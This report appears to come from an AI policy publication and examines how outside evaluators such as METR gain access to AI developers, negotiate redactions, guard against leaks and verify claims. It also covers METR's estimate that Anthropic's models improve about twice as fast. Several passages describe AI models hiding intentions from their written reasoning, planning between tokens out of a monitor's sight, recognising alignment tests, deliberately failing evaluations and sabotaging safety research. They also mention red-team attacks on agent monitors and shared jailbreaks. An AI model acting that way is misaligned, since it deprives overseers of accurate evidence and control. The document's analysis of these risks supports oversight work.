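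| Internal documents | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion | Training methods, compute, unpublished incidents, gaps in monitoring |
| Staff interviews | Whether the people who did the work agree with the official account | Whatever the person knows, including matters unrelated to the review |
| Employee-like access | Whether safeguards work in daily use; problems nobody thought to ask about | Almost everything the developer does not specifically exclude |

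An evaluator who tests a model with its safeguards off can tell whether it is refusing to answer or doesn't know the answer, but not whether the developer has a better way of running it. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm or deny a list of assumptions, including that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance the company had seen, and that no ability depended on tools or settings METR lacked. METR also asked Anthropic to show the answers to Anthropic's employees, who would be well placed to spot a false one.

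In response to the list, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up. An evaluator who could see only the model's answers would have had little chance of discovering the mistake.

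METR also wanted to compare the written answers with what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistency. This is weak evidence because one employee sees only part of the work. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more compute had gone into the newer model.

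Evaluators who work inside a company can run their own tests. METR's *Updates* list two exercises, published in March and October 2026, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and then OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company computers, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) lists what Anthropic holds back, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It withholds architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors, and because it thinks such details are risky to leak and seldom relevant to risk. Staff can share relevant details with explicit approval. On other subjects, Anthropic encourages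 employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment.

The exclusion is reasonable for most details of architecture, but it could cause trouble for one of the assumptions on METR's 2025 list. METR asked whether the model did an unusual amount of computation between tokens. If it did, it might be able to plan something without leaving any text for a monitor to read. An evaluator who relies on visible reasoning needs to know whether the model does this, though a yes or no would usually be enough.

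Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions those agents work under, and the models' alignment. They want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate urgent concerns.

Outside evaluators need skill as well as access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they are testing and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that an evaluator who tests a model without the software that turns it into an agent may miss much of what it can do, since good software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

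### Who controls the report

春夏冬 describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives outside evaluators. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what the evaluator sees for a narrow study and must approve the results before publication. At the next level, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require cuts only to information in categories agreed beforehand, and the evaluator can say publicly whether a cut was justified. The top level adds employee-like access, which only METR's team has so far.

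Even at the top level, Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs to one of the agreed categories. Suppose METR wrote that a monitor had missed most attacks, and Anthropic ruled the miss rate sensitive. METR would have to remove the number, but it could still tell readers what access it had received and that it disagreed with the cut.

An evaluator should insist on the right to speak about redactions, even if it has to give up something else to get it. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the company left a report alone or removed much of its substance. Under METR's October 2026 policy, METR can disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. METR relied on those terms in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026).

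METR's terms changed a great deal in a year, though not steadily in one direction:

| METR's work | What it saw | The company's control over publication | What METR could say about cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | The full report, an internal review, written answers, one interview | Review before publication, under a confidentiality agreement | Whether the cuts in Anthropic's report were justified, without revealing secrets |
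| *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies, May 2026 | Internal models with their raw reasoning; private information on their use and monitoring | No approval of the report, but each company could redact or anonymise private information about itself | Which cuts mattered to the conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | The internal version of the report only | A veto, and the right to redact any part | That Anthropic had made no cuts |
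| Employee-like access at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what the company's own risk team sees | No veto; cuts only in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | What access it had, and whether the cuts were justified |

### METR's reviews before November 2026

In the pilot review, Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions on four points: what kind of material it had cut, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced them fairly against the public's interest, and whether the cuts affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Other evaluators could use the same four points. METR vouched that the cuts were marked, so readers knew the rest of the text was intact. METR also persuaded Anthropic to say more about the redacted evidence that its newer models were not dramatically more capable than older ones.

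Anthropic did not change the review. METR understood informally that the company would check only for leaks and would not interfere with the conclusions. Future contracts should put this in writing, because an informal understanding gives evaluators little protection when the company dislikes their findings.

METR's published review covered the last draft of Anthropic's report and listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues. Its review of an earlier draft had listed 6 significant and 17 minor ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems between drafts, which improved the report, but readers of the published review learned little about how reliable Anthropic's work was before METR checked it.

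METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* in March 2026. It wrote one review of the report it had first received and another of the corrected version, and recommended that people read the first review. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Its main worry was that the model might have recognised the alignment tests and behaved better in them.

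In May, METR published two harsher reviews on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not support the conclusion that the risk was very low, but accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it. An evaluator should therefore report both whether a company's conclusion about a risk is right and whether its published argument supports that conclusion.

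For the *Frontier Risk Report*, the four companies gave up the right to approve what METR published about the industry, though they saw a draft a week before publication. But a company could leave the project silently at any time before it approved the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell from the report whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

METR disclosed other compromises. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, because it needs good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The companies also removed interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR did not mention those cuts individually because it judged that they did not matter enough. METR stood by its conclusions,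 but readers have to rely on its judgement that no important evidence is missing, and it wants the companies to invite it back.

The October review came out five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, but under older, weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had begun work before the announcement. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed their work.

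The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low in July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They doubted that the report's methods would reliably have revealed a high risk. The unredacted report included real examples of worrying behaviour and of how the company's monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought that two routes to sabotage of safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items. Readers of the review could therefore learn that the redacted evidence made these risks look worse, without seeing the evidence itself.

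An evaluator can have extensive access and still not be free to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February report. It received the unredacted text, 110 pages of further material, and answers to more than 70 questions over two months, but Anthropic kept the right to veto or redact the review.

An evaluator can have all the rights it needs and still publish too little evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, objects to relying on evaluators' opaque judgement. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. An accountant can certify a company's books because other accountants know what the certificate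 means. Loss-of-control evaluations have no equivalent, so an evaluator should publish its reasoning and as much evidence as its contract permits.

### Money, deadlines and private conversations

Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it for money or operations. METR is funded by donations, accepts no money from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, it also took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. METR discloses that it does accept free use of AI companies' models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing one company's goodwill would not bankrupt it, but it would lose access to that company's models and staff and could not use money to replace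 that access.

Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, directly. Anthropic says money for evaluators should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither exists yet. The company aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators. Until then, a paid evaluator should state in its report who paid and whether the fee or any future work depended on the findings.

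A developer that cannot veto a report may still be able to delay it until people have lost interest. SecureBio's review of the February report came out in July, and METR's pilot review took ten weeks. Some of that time goes to useful questions, but a contract should give the company a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to request redactions, after which the evaluator can publish. Urgent findings need a faster route, because a warning about a model already in use inside the company may be needed before the next quarterly report.

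Private interviews matter because a manager in the room can change what an employee says. The employee also needs to know in advance what they may tell the evaluator. Disagreement about this led to a dispute at OpenAI.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter,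 the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the researchers shared something they should have kept secret. If the researchers did, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act, since a company that cannot control its secrets will give evaluators less access. But whichever account is right, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions, and METR would then receive poorer information without knowing it.

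A developer can reduce this risk by giving staff a short written list of what they may not share and permitting everything else. The developer should also name someone who can settle doubtful cases the same day, and should promise not to punish honest mistakes. Anthropic's instruction to treat evaluators like colleagues, with a few listed exceptions, comes close to this approach. The law gives limited help. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but it does not include private evaluators among those recipients.

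### The evaluator as a possible leak

An evaluator that works with several developers holds secrets about each one that the others would like to know. METR therefore limits what its own staff can learn. It gives unreleased models random animal code names, such as "playful-panda", and staff use them even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. The people evaluating a model also work in a separate, secret copy of METR's code.

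METR's policy also covers less obvious leaks. The name of a meeting can appear on a screen outside the room. An employee who confirms that METR does not have access to one company's model helps a listener work out by elimination whose model it does have. A bet on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. METR gives new staff practice interviews with awkward questions and keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

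Attackers tested METR's defences twice in 2026. METR (2026) described both incidents in August and believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The app that controlled them, much of it written by an AI, had a flaw that silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the password that lets a program use a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use models heavily and the credits were a gift, so nobody saw a bill. The key worked only for public models, and the separation between staff limited the damage because this researcher had no sensitive access.

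In May, attackers used AI agents to probe METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database should have held only data from public models, but someone had put sensitive model data in it by mistake. An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw.

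The May incident is the more worrying one for developers because METR's staff put data in the wrong place despite sound rules for separating it. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems, and added alerts for unusual use of keys. Before granting access, a developer should ask an evaluator about its past incidents and what it changed afterward, keeping in mind that an evaluator that reports no incidents may just have poor monitoring.

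Embedding evaluators inside a company reduces the danger of leaks because documents can stay on the company's machines, but the evaluators still remember what they learn. Anthropic's agreement therefore separates its six evaluators from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. The drawback is that a METR colleague who has seen the same problem at another company may be unable to warn them.

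### Checking a claim without seeing the data

Evaluators can check some claims with mathematics or special hardware, without ever holding the secret. The simplest tool is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a standard function such as SHA-256. In a *hash commitment*, a developer publishes the hash of its evaluation plan before a test and shows the plan to an evaluator afterwards. If the evaluator computes the same hash, the developer has not changed the plan, including any threshold in it, since publishing the hash.

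A hash alone doesn't hide the contents of a predictable file. If the developer published the hash of a whole-number score from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and find the match. The developer should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, and reveal the string only to the evaluator.

Commitments also make spot checks fairer, because the developer cannot swap in better transcripts after learning which ones the evaluator chose. Suppose a developer commits to 10,000 graded transcripts and the evaluator then chooses 150 at random to regrade. If 2% of the grades are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%.

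A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that runs a program in encrypted memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it ran. A developer could load its model into an enclave, an evaluator could load its secret questions, and both would receive only the score. But both would have to trust the chip, which may be in the developer's own building. *TEE.fail*, published by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue in October 2025, showed that a person with physical access could extract signing keys from current Intel and AMD systems with less than $1,000 of equipment. A developer with such a key could fake the statement. It would be safer to keep the machine where neither side can open it alone.

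A *zero-knowledge proof* lets you convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to prove to a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to her, have different colours. She hides them behind her back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again, and you say whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can be confident that the colours differ, but she still does not know which ball is red.

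A developer can use the same principle to prove that a model with a particular hash gave a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. However, these proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and a test of an AI agent can involve thousands of runs of a much larger model.

*Inference* means running a trained model, and Anthropic's late-2026 work on *provable inference* concerns proof of what a model has run. In one method that takes less compute, whoever runs the model commits to its inputs and outputs, and a trusted machine reruns a random sample. Honest reruns can differ slightly because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, so the checker has to allow small differences without leaving room to cheat.

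Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. To verify disarmament, they need to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its owner cannot let them see the design. An *information barrier* is a closed device that measures the object's radiation and shows only a green or red light. Britain and Norway began developing one in 2007. The owner must be sure that the device does not leak its measurements, and the inspector must be sure that the owner has not rigged it to show green. They can build several copies together, choose one at random to use, and let the inspector take another apart.

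In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to verify warheads without taking the secret measurement. Inspectors would fire neutrons through a warhead at a set of detectors. The owner would preload each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring it to an agreed total. If the total was 1,000 and a genuine warhead would add 300 to a detector, the owner would load 700. A genuine warhead would then bring every detector to 1,000, which reveals nothing about its shape, while a fake would leave a visible pattern. The inspectors would randomly choose which preloaded detectors to use with the reference warhead and which to use with the object under test, so the owner could not load a special set to disguise a fake.

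The method requires a reference warhead that everyone knows is real. If the reference is a fake, the inspector learns only that two fakes match. AI developers face the same problem, because even a perfect proof about a model with a certain hash is worthless if customers or staff are using a different model.

A proof also cannot show that the developer ran the right test. A company could prove that its model scored 12% on a quiz unrelated to the danger, or that it scored badly after an hour of half-hearted elicitation. It could run ten tests and prove only the most favourable result. The model might also have recognised the test and deliberately failed. Someone must choose in advance what a proof will establish, whereas METR made its most useful discoveries at Anthropic by asking follow-up questions about documents.

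The two approaches work better together. The developer could commit to a hash of the model's weights before the evaluator chooses the test. After its own elicitation specialists had worked on the model, the evaluator could run its questions in an enclave. A colleague embedded at the company could then check the logs to see whether staff were using the model with that hash.

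## Anthropic and METR in 2026: conclusions published, evidence withheld

Between August and October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its answer on 5 November, along with a review of what Anthropic had said publicly on the subject in August. Anthropic kept the main conclusions but removed most of the evidence for them. METR marked and explained these redactions carefully, but readers cannot check its most important claims.

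### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, stayed from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews, compared with one for METR's pilot review a year earlier.

Anthropic also gave the team a great deal of internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this data, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the compute used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. The team therefore depended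 heavily on figures that Anthropic had produced.

Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was right to disclose this, because a company can steer an investigation by dropping a question, even if it redacts nothing.

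### About twice as fast

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear measure of success. METR calls it highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

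That interval depends on one way of doing the analysis. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Models are also getting close to the top score on the benchmarks, so further improvement hardly shows.

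METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of improvement has doubled, AI would be adding 0.8 times the old rate, and without AI the company would be improving at 1.2 times the old rate. If the new rate is only 1.4 times the old one, AI would be adding about 0.3 times the old rate. METR thinks other factors contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

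AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers told METR there were "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text, but could not stop METR from disclosing that there were redactions. METR said at the top of its report that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

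METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Algorithmic progress means using better methods to get a more capable model from the same compute.

This meets the usual standard for a redaction statement. Its weakest part is the reason, because Anthropic gave the same one for every redaction. A rival can use a forecast to judge how fast it has to move, and may be able to use a description of a bottleneck to choose which problem to work on. Disclosing these facts would do different amounts of harm, and they go out of date at different speeds. An itemised list of reasons, like the one American courts demand from agencies, would have let readers judge each redaction separately.

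Readers can check METR's conclusions to very different degrees:

| Conclusion | What a reader can check | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving faster than before | Public index scores show the change | Scores of unreleased models |
| The rate has roughly doubled | How the estimate changes when the trend line does | How METR weighed the redacted measures |
| Growth in compute does not explain it | Little beyond outside guesses about compute | METR's reading of internal data |
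| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Whether other explanations fit the public scores | METR's reasons |
| No obvious bottleneck lies ahead | Very little | Anthropic's data and METR's analysis of it |

Outsiders began checking within days. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's published graph under several assumptions. In one version, Anthropic's scores jump when the larger Mythos models arrive and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before.

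dprkay also learned things from the graph that Anthropic may have preferred to keep quiet. METR had given the unreleased models labels such as "Model 2", but two of them had the same dates as public models. dprkay inferred that each was another version of the public model, and guessed from the timing and the score of another that it was a Mythos model. This is mosaic inference by one reader with an AI assistant. METR could have made it harder by shifting each date at random by a week or two and saying so in the caption. That would hardly change a trend measured over a year.

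A more serious challenge is that AI assistance may have had little to do with the acceleration in Anthropic's scores. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models then, which use reinforcement learning to get better at working through problems, and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's scores show one similar acceleration, in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

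METR partly agrees, since it thinks non-AI factors helped at the start. The dispute is about what keeps the pace high now. Public scores cannot settle that, because both explanations predict a steeper line. METR saw relevant evidence, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but did not work on this project or see the unredacted report.

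This redaction is the most serious one for readers. The speed-up may be a one-time gain if better training methods caused it, but if AI caused it, each better model may help build the next one sooner.

METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion would help more here than it would with a simple count of failures. Anthropic could show the same evidence to another evaluator and ask that evaluator to write down an estimate before learning METR's. The second estimate is the only additional information that would have to become public.

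Anthropic has said it broadly agrees with METR, but its agreement is weak confirmation because the company has a stake in the finding. The finding makes regulation more likely, which gives Anthropic a reason to play it down. It could also impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when the report came out.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's companion review compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR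 calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra summarises it, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

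No method in use can tell 1.97 from 2. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the doubt that would have changed how people read it. The company could have written something like this:

> We estimate that AI is making our research slightly less than twice as fast. The estimate is uncertain, and the true speedup may be above the twofold threshold in our safety policy.

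A rival would learn very little from the omitted uncertainty that the published wording had not already revealed, so there was little reason to keep it secret. When a developer does not know whether a figure is above or below a threshold, it should say so in the public version.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. People who relied on the August wording had about three months less warning than they could have had.

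When METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report, it had already recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators. It also criticised the company for overlooking the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic had considered that possibility by August, but it gave the public a more reassuring account than it gave METR.

### Should the evidence be public?

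In September, before METR finished its work at Anthropic, Cotra had made the general case for publishing evidence. She argued that if evaluators published as much evidence as they could, readers could form their own views on hard scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluators' judgement, though they would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying.

Cotra expects three benefits. First, companies would learn from each other in enough detail to copy what works, which seldom happens in private because sharing details with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Second, scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company employees do, could help write safety standards. Third, everyone could judge the evaluators. When an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it was careless or too friendly to the company.

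She accepts that redactions and limited staff time make full openness impossible. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can, which is not true of the November report.

Cotra's own analysis of that report shows how much depends on evidence that readers cannot see. Anthropic's overall progress comes partly from more compute and partly from better methods. If each used to supply half, and the pace of overall progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before. If methods used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

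Improving methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally and compute stays fixed, the work required rises with the square of the speed-up, so tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much work. Her range therefore becomes four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

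Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which is close to her figure. This is weak support because, as METR warned in its May review, people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

If we start instead from METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same steps give methods improving 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast and an increase in work of about 2.6 to 3.2 times, before any adjustment for harder problems. Readers can't tell which figure to believe without the evidence that Anthropic removed.

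The argument for secrecy is stronger here than for most safety findings. If rapid progress is itself a danger, publishing a fact that helps a second company double its pace adds to the danger. A rival that knew which bottleneck Anthropic had overcome, or which part of training had gained most from AI, could put its own agents to work on the same thing. Cotra's first benefit still holds when companies copy each other's monitoring, but on this view it becomes a harm when they copy each other's ways of accelerating research.

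Her other two benefits still apply, because outside scientists need evidence to decide whether the acceleration will continue, and readers need some way to judge METR. Many specialists had also expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If people who follow the subject closely were that far off, governments with less information are unlikely to have prepared for a doubling.

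Anthropic had also already given rivals the most encouraging fact, that AI can make this much difference. The details could still help them, some much more than others. A breakdown of gains by training technique is close to a list of instructions, while a single figure for total algorithmic progress mostly shows how far ahead Anthropic is. METR could perhaps also have described the kind of reasoning behind its 80% estimate without revealing the data. To invent an example, it could have written, "We compared projects that used AI heavily with similar projects that did not."

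Anthropic could also promise to release some of the material later. If progress is now twice as fast, methods become outdated sooner, and a detail that once needed a year of secrecy may now need about six months. A delayed release would not help anyone who had to act at once, but it would let outsiders check whether METR's judgement had been good.

Anthropic's own proposals make permanent secrecy harder to defend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and in early December he proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Outsiders could not enforce such a limit without seeing measurements like those Anthropic withheld from METR's readers.

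### Figures that companies choose to publish

Anthropic does publish some data on how AI helps its research. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This does not mean they do eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job and AI may write longer programs to do the same thing.

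Even so, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the figure in July to estimate how much more each researcher was getting done. He assumed that the new code was as good and concise as the old and tried several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. His result is also not directly comparable with METR's factor of two, which describes how fast the models improve. Cotra's calculation shows that researchers may have to get far more done to achieve that factor of two.

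In *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

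| | METR on Anthropic | OpenAI on itself |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How fast finished models improve | How often agents complete research tasks |
| Who made the estimate | An outside evaluator, largely from company data | The company |
| Detail by type of work | None public | Success rates for different kinds of task |
| What it leaves open | Which parts of the research AI speeds up, and why METR credits AI | How much faster OpenAI's models are improving |

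We can infer little about overall research speed from OpenAI's success rates without further assumptions. Suppose tasks of two to four hours take up half of a researcher's time, and each task an agent completes saves all the time the researcher would have spent on it. At a success rate of 23%, the agents save 11.5% of the researcher's time and raise output by a factor of 1.13. At 46%, they save 23% and raise output by a factor of 1.30. Doubling the success rate therefore increases output by only about 15%. The true effect could be smaller, because people have to check the work, or larger, because cheap agents make it worthwhile to try things that nobody would have attempted before.

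The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. If researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents fail, the rates will rise even if the agents get no better. If they assign harder tasks, the rates may fall even as the agents improve. OpenAI could make the trend easier to interpret by also giving its agents a fixed set of tasks each month.

Still, OpenAI's breakdown shows that a company can publish where its agents are strong and weak without describing its training methods. Anthropic could release similar figures. Readers would learn more from them than from the amount of code its engineers ship, though the figures would not replace the evidence for METR's 80% estimate.

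### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full, unredacted report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing information was commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other developers (White, 2026). She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

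Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request. He recognised a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, but said Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He also wrote that the company's reasoning added to concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, a deadline that had not passed as of 5 December.

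Anthropic's reason for refusing the first request does not justify refusing the second. A parliamentary committee does not build models, so the information could speed up a rival only if it leaked. That is a real risk, especially because committees normally publish the evidence they receive. But Anthropic could reduce it by letting a few members read the report on its premises, or by letting METR explain to them, without the technical details, why it credits AI.

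The committee has limited power to make Anthropic hand over the evidence. It can order people in Britain to produce documents, but it has no quick way to punish a refusal, and Anthropic is an American company. Congress has stronger powers, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. If Anthropic also refuses the confidential request, it will need to explain why it could trust METR's staff with the evidence but has no safe way to show it to elected officials.

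## Confidential sharing with other developers and governments

A developer that won't publish a finding can still share it privately with people who need it. The MPs who wanted METR's full report suggested this to Anthropic. Private sharing works best when a few recipients can fix a problem that publication would make worse at first.

### When to share privately

One such problem is an unrepaired weakness that several models share. Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that works on its own model and on four rivals' models. It can fix its own in a week, but the rivals will need three weeks from the day they hear about it. If the developer tells them at once but publishes as soon as its own model is safe, attackers have two weeks to use the jailbreak on the other four. If it waits the full three weeks, the rivals can fix their models first. An ordinary software flaw usually has only one maker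 to wait for, but a shared jailbreak has several, so the developer should set a deadline for publication. Otherwise, the slowest company will decide when the public finds out.

Private sharing also helps while someone is still misusing models. If a developer publishes the accounts and habits of a criminal group that is using its model to write ransomware, the group will change them. Other developers that receive the same details privately can search their own logs and ban the group too. A public report after that can warn the group's likely targets, and it hinders the investigators much less.

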